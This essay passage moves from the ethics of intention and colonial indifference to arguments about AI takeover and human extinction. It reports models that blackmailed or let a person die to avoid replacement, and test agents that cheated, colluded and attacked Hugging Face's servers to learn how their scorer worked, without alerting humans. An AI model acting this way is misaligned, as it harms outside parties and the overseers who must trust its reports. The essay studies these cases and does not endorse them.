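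Simons retells an example that the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein used to show that indifference can look worse than an intent to kill. One woman burns down her house to kill a man whose life insurance will pay her. Another burns down her house for the insurance on the building, although she knows that a man asleep inside will die and that he would have left within the hour. Only the first woman intends to kill, but she might regret having no other way to get the money, while the second would rather kill a man than wait an hour.

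Antill generalizes from this kind of case. He thinks that some people who kill on purpose are committed to avoiding it if they can find another way, even a burdensome one. His main example is women who kill abusive partners after trying the police, shelters and relatives. A callous person has no such commitment and would not take a safer alternative that was at all inconvenient. Antill argues that the law takes into account what people would do if an obstacle stood between them and their victims, but not what they would do if they had another way to get what they want.

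Simons replies that Finkelstein's arsonists differ in more than their intentions, since only one of them could have got her money without anyone dying. He thinks that causing a death on purpose is worse than causing it knowingly, if everything else is equal.

Both sides can be right, because killing on purpose is not the same as being hostile. Finkelstein and Antill show that someone who kills on purpose but reluctantly may care more about human life than someone who kills out of indifference. A hostile killer has the indifferent killer's fault, since he will not go to any trouble to spare his victims, and he also wants them to suffer or die. Hostility is therefore worse than indifference when the foresight, alternatives and pressures are the same, though the difference may be small. An official who counts a death as nothing and one who counts it as a tiny gain are nearly alike, and the people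 in the camp would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

Colonial cases of hostility and indifference rarely differ only in motive. An official in Ottawa who had read Bryce's report and left the dormitories unchanged year after year had time to think and cheap ways to save lives. The people at Fort Pitt who hoped the blankets would spread smallpox were under siege and afraid of being killed. Their attempt to infect two men who had come to talk was treacherous, and their purpose was worse than anything the official intended. But he is arguably more culpable, because he had so little reason to let the children die. P. F. Strawson, whose account of blame many of these writers follow, listed both indifference and ill will among the attitudes that people rightly resent in others.

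### How the public judges side effects

People who are not lawyers often call a bad side effect intentional. Joshua Knobe tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park, randomly assigning each person one of two stories (Knobe 2003, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*). In one, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He answers that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

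Eighty-two per cent of those who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had not helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories, so the answers depended on whether the side effect was good or bad.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 other people and a story closer to the colonial cases. A lieutenant sends soldiers to take a hill, knowing that some will be killed and saying he does not care what happens to them. Of the people who read this story, 77 per cent said he had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In another version, his order took the soldiers out of danger, and 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the indifferent leaders an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful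 and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

The samples were small, but a review, *The Knobe Effect*, lists replications with many other stories, in another culture and with children. Researchers disagree about the explanation. Moral judgment may be part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally, or people may know that the chairman did not aim at the harm and say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing him. Bratman's theory is compatible with people's answers under either explanation, since he allows that a person can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it.

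People may decide that an act was wrong before they decide whether its harm was intended, which would be a problem for the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a man to save a rare wildflower. Many people would be more willing to say that he intended the man's death than if he had diverted the trolley to save five lives, although the death plays the same part in both plans.

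The ambiguity of "intentionally" also affects arguments about colonial history. Someone who says that officials intentionally let a people die may mean that they knew and did not care, and the evidence may support this. A court deciding on genocide would take the same sentence to mean that the officials aimed at the deaths. Ordinary people can distinguish the two when asked to. In a study by Francis Shen and his colleagues, which Simons describes, participants sorted stories into the Model Penal Code's categories. They reliably distinguished purpose from knowledge, but not knowledge from recklessness.

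## Why an AI indifferent to humans might kill them

Some researchers fear that an AI could act like the official who clears a camp for its grazing land and gives no weight to the people who die. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the best-known version of their argument, a powerful enough AI might kill everyone without malice, because it had another use for the things that keep people alive.

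### The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made the argument famous with a line in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI neither hates you nor loves you, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that could rebuild the solar system unopposed using molecular nanotechnology, machines that rearrange matter at the smallest scale. It would not need robot armies or blackmail. People would survive only if it took account of them when choosing what to build.

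In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that MIRI quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "intelligence and motivation are in a sense orthogonal". Under this orthogonality thesis, a system can be extremely good at pursuing any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. A companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that more energy, more matter and less interference help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would make fewer if it left people alive. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of Yudkowsky's premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

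Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They outline three of its steps in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's website. More intelligent AIs will increasingly act on their own initiative, their preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone asked for, and those differences will be enough for them to prefer a world without people. With the claim about power added, the argument has four premises:

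1. Someone builds an AI far more capable than people, and it acts in pursuit of goals.
2. Those goals give human lives no weight.
3. The AI can reach its goals better by using resources that humans depend on, or by getting rid of humans.
4. Nobody can stop it.

The orthogonality thesis supports the second premise only weakly, because it shows that an AI could have such goals, not that it would. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) adds that most possible goals for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would be very bad for humans. But developers do not draw goals at random, so the proportion of possible goals that are bad is weak evidence of what training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore depend heavily on their separate claim that training gives AIs preferences nobody asked for.

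### Doubts about the goals and the power

A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers want, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

AI systems may improve gradually, and could spend years strong enough to be useful but too weak to take over. During that time, they might gain more by cooperating with people than by fighting them. A reader of Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested the first AI to try to eradicate humanity might fail, in which case later attempts would come after a near miss. Other readers thought competing AIs were more likely than a single dominant one. But competition may not protect people, since the AIs could divide the resources among themselves and leave humanity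 out of the negotiations.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want so much, since many people stop working once they have enough, and an AI might be content with a few solar panels. He answers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one small panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that training on harder and harder problems rewards persistence, that persistent systems will always be more profitable, and that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a diligent one to serve it. This explains well why companies will keep making determined problem-solvers, but it explains less convincingly why a system that works hard at its assigned task would seek unlimited resources for purposes of its own.

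Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, expects AI systems to aim at particular states of the world, as a chess program aims at checkmate. He thinks a system that aims at the wrong state is much more dangerous than one that only does accidental damage. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the prospect of superintelligence altogether. He blames the harms that worry him on reckless experiments by companies pursuing it, and thinks they could avoid those harms by concentrating on useful products. He could be right about those harms even if someone eventually builds a superintelligence.

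80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among responses to the book. The charge of unfalsifiability is fairest against the fourth premise, because nobody can safely test whether people could stop an AI far more capable than themselves. Researchers can at least study how training shapes goals in weaker systems.

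### Three routes to human death

If the premises are true, an AI could kill people as a side effect of its industry, to remove a threat, or because it wanted them dead.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". Factories and power stations might heat the planet beyond what humans can bear. An AI might also surround the Sun with energy collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and leave Earth to freeze. Soares adds that an AI could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares's post, thinks that rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate is much more plausible, and more important, than the loss of sunlight.

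Soares also argues that an AI might kill humans to remove a threat. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all closely enough to prevent that. A weaker AI might have a more immediate reason to kill people if it could not be sure of winning a conflict while most of them were alive.

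An AI that killed people because they might threaten it would be killing on purpose, even if it bore them no ill will, because their deaths would be its means to safety. It would meet the test of intention that separated the hostile official from the indifferent one, since it would have no reason to attack people who could never threaten it or who were about to die anyway. By contrast, an AI that overheated the planet would not intend the deaths that followed, because it would carry on just as readily if people somehow survived the heat. An AI that gives human lives no weight may therefore still plan to end them.

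Yudkowsky's line about atoms falls between these two cases. An AI that took people apart for material would have no use for their deaths themselves, but it could hardly get the material without killing them, so calling the deaths a side effect would be strained.

The third route is hostility, which the indifference argument does not depend on. A hostile AI wants, as an end in itself, to kill people or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so a system might develop strong preferences about them, and some of those could be malign.

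The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book combines the first two routes. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* describes how Sable, a fictional AI, escapes and seeks power by engineering a virus that causes widespread cancer, so that people must depend on AI-designed treatments while it secures its position. Later, Sable's fusion plants multiply until Earth is too hot for humans but not for its factories, and the oceans boil away. The last people die as a side effect rather than in a coordinated strike.

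### What it would cost to spare humanity

Some opponents of the argument say that the solar system is big enough for an AI to leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replies that this is no reason to expect that it will. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would lose about that share of its energy. The same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any particular stranger, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to.

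The figure is for a gap that moves with Earth. A fixed gap would have to run all the way around Earth's orbit and would take up about four parts in 100,000 of the sphere, equivalent to $7 million of Arnault's money. That is nearly a hundred thousand times the area of the moving gap, but an AI with no regard for people would refuse to leave either one.

Keeping people alive without preserving Earth would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky uses this number to argue that the size of the solar system does not matter, because an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a small one.

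Christiano accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, mostly by letting it expand sooner, perhaps by about a month. If the gain is that small, he argues, even a very slight wish to keep people alive would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many things they care little about, such as protecting the environment and respecting gods they doubt exist. He thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

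Suppose an AI cares enough about humans that it would give up a certain share of all the resources it could ever obtain to keep them alive. It spares them if doing so takes less than that share.

| Share the AI would give up | Cost: one part in a trillion | Cost: one part in a billion | Cost: four parts in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Humans die | Humans die | Humans die |
| One part in 100 billion | Humans live | Humans die | Humans die |
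| One part in a million | Humans live | Humans live | Humans die |
| One part in a hundred | Humans live | Humans live | Humans live |

An AI with exactly zero regard for people kills them if sparing them would take any of its resources. One that would give up a millionth of its resources spares them if doing so takes either of the shares Christiano suggests. The AI in the second row can also be called indifferent if sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, because the prospect of their deaths does not change what it does. It is not indifferent in this sense if sparing them takes only a trillionth. It resembles the official who would have waited until spring because he would have lost so little by waiting.

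Christiano's argument implies that an AI's slight dislike of people would be as decisive as a slight regard for them. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to have people dead would kill them even if that slowed its expansion by a few weeks.

The last column represents an impatient AI, which values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay expansion by less than a month. A month's delay would make this AI lose about 0.4 per cent of what it wants, so a regard for people of one part in a million is far too weak to make it wait. The same delay would matter very little to an AI that plans over cosmic spans of time.

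Greenblatt gives two other reasons why an AI's slight regard for people might not protect them. If several AIs are racing for the same resources and cannot agree to slow down, any that pauses to protect people may lose much of its share to the others. An AI might also never act on a slight wish to keep people alive, because organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to their main work. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He thinks it is possible, but less likely, that an AI that does not care at all would kill people incidentally for resources.

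### Whether slight regard would be the right kind

Soares concedes that an AI may well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but doubts that existing people would benefit. He told another reader that his post was meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

He and Yudkowsky develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book. An AI's small preference for humans would interact with its other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still eliminate malaria mosquitoes, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people. An AI that wanted to give free people what they want might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might also count all animals as people, almost equally, and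 build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Most of these examples are better evidence that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. In many of them people survive, though confined or altered. The more serious possibility is that an AI would replace humans. If it likes something about them, it may be able to make beings that have more of it, and then it has no reason to keep the originals. Soares and many people who worry about extinction count such a replacement as death.

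One reader replied to Soares that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect beings who already exist. It would need to avoid harming the humans in its way, but not to like humans especially or want to create more of them. This would keep it from replacing humans with other beings, because creating new beings cannot satisfy a wish to leave particular people alone.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI is unlikely to care even slightly about humans by chance. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, so any given cause would probably get nothing. But humans are among the things an AI is most likely to have some preference about, because people make these systems and train them largely on human writing. Christiano's case is stronger on this point, though he cannot show that the preference would be kind.

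### Trade between unequal parties

People might also survive if they had something to offer an AI. The usual reply is that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is because nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them payment. She points out that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as clearing pipes, spying and keeping other insects off crops. She guesses that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, less than a person would charge. The comparison fails because an AI could talk to people.

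Grace notes that even someone with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which may save a stronger party the trouble of killing them. This offer would be worth something during a takeover, but much less if the planet were becoming too hot to live on, because people would have nowhere to go. Grace also concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, though perhaps long after they become powerful.

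Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs and buns cuts two countries' combined labour from 76 hours to 70. But the principle assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. A farmer might use a field to grow food that an AI values at 10, when the AI could use the same field to make something it values at 1,000. The AI would then gain more by taking the field than by trading for the food. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to horses after the arrival of cars, and to Native Americans whose land Europeans found more profitable than their labour.

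Being useful to an AI would not guarantee people a good life. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that farmers need chickens for their eggs and have bred and housed them to lay as many as possible, with terrible results for the chickens. An AI that needed humans for something might treat them similarly, and stop keeping them once it found a better source of what they provided.

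Greenblatt thinks an AI might also keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would trade for them, or because it hoped for kind treatment from distant civilisations that it could never communicate with but whose choices it could predict. The second idea is called acausal trade. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brains as data and sell them to aliens, but considers most of these hopes implausible. They also require the AI to care about such bargains, which Greenblatt admits is not obvious.

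### Estimates of the deaths

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs had already taken effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. His count of deaths includes anyone an AI changed, without their consent, into a very different person. He calls the notes containing these estimates low-effort and their topic very speculative.

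He thinks the largest risk comes from industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives about a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from expansion. After allowing for AIs that care a good deal more and AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

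| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | About 30 per cent of people die on average, including in extinction |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5 per cent, if expansion has not killed everyone | About 25 per cent of people die on average, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4 per cent | An 8 per cent chance of many deaths, including in extinction |

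Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half. In an earlier exchange under Soares's post, he had put the chance of an AI killing more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover at 50 per cent, and he later lowered it to about 20 per cent. Christiano estimated in the same exchange that a takeover had a roughly 50 per cent chance of killing billions.

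In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin gives a higher estimate, expecting about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would always weigh the tradeoffs as calmly as Greenblatt supposes. A discovery in physics might overturn its picture of the world and lead it to try to kill everyone, even at great sacrifice and risk to itself. If so, the ease of sparing people would protect them less than the table suggests. Nobody has observed such a mind, so his objection is a good reason to distrust precise estimates but a weak reason to prefer 89 per cent to 50.

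MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless there is an aggressive policy response in the near term. Greenblatt's 25 per cent assumes that a takeover has already happened, while MIRI's estimate does not, so the two differ by more than the figures suggest. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also describes ways in which AI could kill all or almost all humans, but presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

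Greenblatt's result depends most on the 85 per cent chance he gives to an AI having slight regard for people. A reader who accepted his reasoning replied that he could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. The reader gave 1 per cent to an AI learning such a preference in training, and attributed most of the rest to trade with aliens. If the chance is 12 per cent and Greenblatt's other assumption is unchanged, the chance that slight regard exists and is enough to save people from industrial expansion falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

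## What colonial history can and cannot show about an indifferent AI

Some writers on AI use colonial history to argue that a small force can overpower a much larger one, and others use it to suggest how a stronger party might treat a weaker one.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answers people who thought that an AI starting out in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need godlike technology to take over the world. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean had no such technology. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and their men fought mostly with swords. Kokotajlo describes their conquests as largely diplomatic, because each victory brought allies for the next battle. His examples are partly a selection of winners. He concedes that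 perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Epidemics also weakened the American empires, though they didn't help the Portuguese in Asia. His argument supports the premise that people might be unable to stop an AI, but it has no bearing on whether the AI would care about them.

The physicist Stephen Hawking compared aliens to Columbus, but he used a different comparison for AI. National Geographic (2018) quotes him as saying that meeting an advanced civilisation "could be like Native Americans encountering Columbus". In answers to the public that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, he said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence", and compared humans to ants whose nest lies where someone wants to build a hydroelectric plant. The engineer floods the anthill without hating ants, whereas the aliens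 Hawking imagined were looking for planets to conquer. Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014) criticised his warnings about both aliens and AI. The anthill argument does not depend on Hawking's fame, which is not evidence about AI.

The colonial episodes closest to the anthill analogy are those in which officials let people die while pursuing other goals, not the campaigns of Cortés.

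### Where the likeness holds

The captain of the St. Peter's wanted to deliver his cargo, and the authorities at Victoria wanted smallpox out of their town. Thousands of people died, although neither aim required any deaths. An AI whose factories overheated the planet would similarly kill people without needing them to die. The colonial cases are good evidence that a powerful party can be dangerous to live beside even if it bears no ill will.

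Officials also discounted warnings. The department in Ottawa had Peter Bryce's figures on tuberculosis in residential schools and kept filling the same dormitories. Here the officials resemble AI developers more than the AI itself, which might foresee the deaths without being warned. But developers have a motive to heed warnings that those officials lacked, because a misaligned AI could kill them and their families too.

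The colonized could seldom punish anyone for these deaths. After the measles epidemic in Fiji, the heaviest penalty was a letter of disapproval. John Poyer, who kept influenza out of American Samoa, governed through Samoan chiefs, so he had a practical reason to protect their people. But the government in Fiji also needed its chiefs and still let measles reach them, so needing people does not guarantee that a government will protect them. People can still shut down today's AI systems, so the comparison with powerless victims holds only if an AI becomes too powerful to shut down.

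### Where it breaks down

Colonisers often needed the people they conquered. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, participants noted that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and that the Spanish worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Tlaxcala, who had fought on the Spanish side, received better treatment after the conquest. An AI that could run its own mines and factories would have no such reason to keep anyone alive, so it would be more dangerous than the colonisers were. Even while the AI still needed human help, that need would give people little protection, since colonisers who needed labour worked many people to death.

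Colonizers shared human sympathies with their victims and had critics among their own people. Winter's *Conquest* recounts how Bartolomé de Las Casas accompanied the conquistador Diego Velázquez and later denounced the massacres in Cuba, Mexico and Peru. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish legalism and Catholicism were hard to reconcile with colonial atrocities, so Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike. The need for such excuses suggests that conscience had some influence, though often not enough to prevent atrocities. An AI might have no conscience to appeal to, though it might absorb some human moral feeling from the writing it learns from, including that of people like Las Casas.

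Many colonial deaths resulted from ignorance of disease, and a highly capable AI would have much less of it. Its knowledge would make people safer if it gave their lives even slight weight, because it would see the danger in time to avoid it. Captain Atkinson said he would have refused to pass the Talune at Apia if he had known about the influenza. But foresight would not help people if the AI gave their lives no weight. The AI would then be like the official in version (b) of the march.

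The role of disease also means that the colonial death rate cannot be applied to AI. An AI would not bring new infections merely by arriving, so it would have to do damage in some other way.

Colonial indifference was usually mixed with contempt or cruelty. Henry Bouquet called the people he was fighting "Vermine", and Las Casas wrote that conquistadors took pleasure in their cruelty. Contempt may explain some of the neglect that looks like indifference, so the colonial record may lead us to overestimate how much harm indifference does by itself. An AI without contempt would have no reason to pursue cruelty for its own sake. The settlers' desire for land is a closer parallel than their contempt to the desire for energy and materials that Yudkowsky expects an AI to have. Indifferent settlers were a much greater threat to a people once they wanted that people's land. If an AI wanted nothing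 that people depend on, its indifference might do them little harm.

### From "can" to "must"

One clear case is enough to show that indifference can cause mass death, and colonial history has several. It therefore doesn't follow that people will be safe just because an AI has no reason to hate them.

It is much harder to show that indifference usually kills, let alone that it must. A historian would have to count the times a powerful party did not care about a weaker one and left it unharmed, and these leave few records because nothing happened. Even a complete count would cover only human beings, with human needs and loyalties. An AI might be worse than the colonisers because it needs nobody, or better because it knew how to spare people and would give up very little by doing so. We cannot tell which from colonial history, because it depends on what the AI wants and how much it values human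 lives.

### Harm without apparent malice in present systems

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that researchers placed AI models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account. Under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to reach their goals or stay in operation. A reader's summary, *Literature Review*, says the study covered 16 models, some of which resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, or let a person die. They did so without being prompted to misbehave, in response to a threat to replace them or a conflict over goals.

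If a model lets someone die because that person is about to replace it, it is using the death to stay in operation. That is closer to an AI removing a threat than to an engineer flooding an anthill. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* notes that the extreme scenarios were fictional, which is the main objection to drawing conclusions from the results. A model might recognise a contrived situation and continue it as it would continue a story. The researchers also designed the scenarios to put models under pressure, so the results are evidence of what models can do under stress, not of how often they would do it in ordinary work.

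In July 2026, AI agents harmed an outside company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test involved thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. About 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to cooperate, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained private database records.

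Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written as they worked. They published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

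The investigators had other AI agents sort the reasons given by 100 of the attackers, all of which had joined during the busiest hour. Most of these attackers gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
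| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another did decline to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or rebooting the company's machines.

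The agents favored one another over the company. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human and none that did, so the swarm had nobody who reported what was happening, as Las Casas and Bryce had. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that this is partly because the agents came from much the same model and received similar instructions, so they tended to think alike. If he is right, a group of AIs may produce fewer internal critics than a colonial society did.

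The table's figures are less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel that it would have been very hard for them to tell if the model had held back the most worrying material, though they do not think it did. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully reveal why it acted.

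Neither case shows how a far more capable AI would weigh human lives. The life at stake in Anthropic's experiments was fictional, and the real harm to Hugging Face put nobody's life at risk. An agent that will break into a company's servers to pass a test might still refuse to kill anyone for the same purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether such an AI would crash a self-driving taxi to kill a researcher who was about to discover the hack. Nobody knows, and the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. A more capable system would also be trained differently, and might foresee harm better without caring more about it.

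### Whether an AI can intend anything

Some people object to describing these events in terms of motives at all. Patel says the main criticism of his article on the attack was that it made the AIs sound too human. On this view, an agent that writes "we should continue" is producing text like its training data, and readers supply the intention.

Cotra agrees that the agents' drives are in many ways alien. But she points out that developers train these systems first to imitate human writing, which gives them human concepts, and then to succeed at difficult tasks, which makes them pursue goals. She thinks it would be "silly" not to say that they have motives and goals. Training may have directly rewarded some of the agents' habits, such as leaving messages for one another. But the agents cannot have rehearsed the whole attack in training, since they planned and revised it as they went along.

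The agents showed Bratman's marks of intention, which supports her view. They worked out means to an end and changed their plans when a method failed. One coordinator sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. It seemed to stop pursuing those systems when the others found no connection, although its run ended soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. That behaviour suggests that the attack was a means to passing the test, whether or not the agent was conscious.

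Intention in this sense is enough to predict what an AI will do, but not to blame it. Blame normally assumes someone who can understand why an act was wrong and answer for it, and it is doubtful that present AI systems can. "Culpable indifference" may therefore be the wrong term for an AI that gives human lives no weight, even if its indifference is real and dangerous. The term applies more easily to the people who build and run these systems. A developer who saw a substantial risk to other people's lives and took it to release a system sooner could be reckless in the ordinary sense, like the captain of the St. Peter's.
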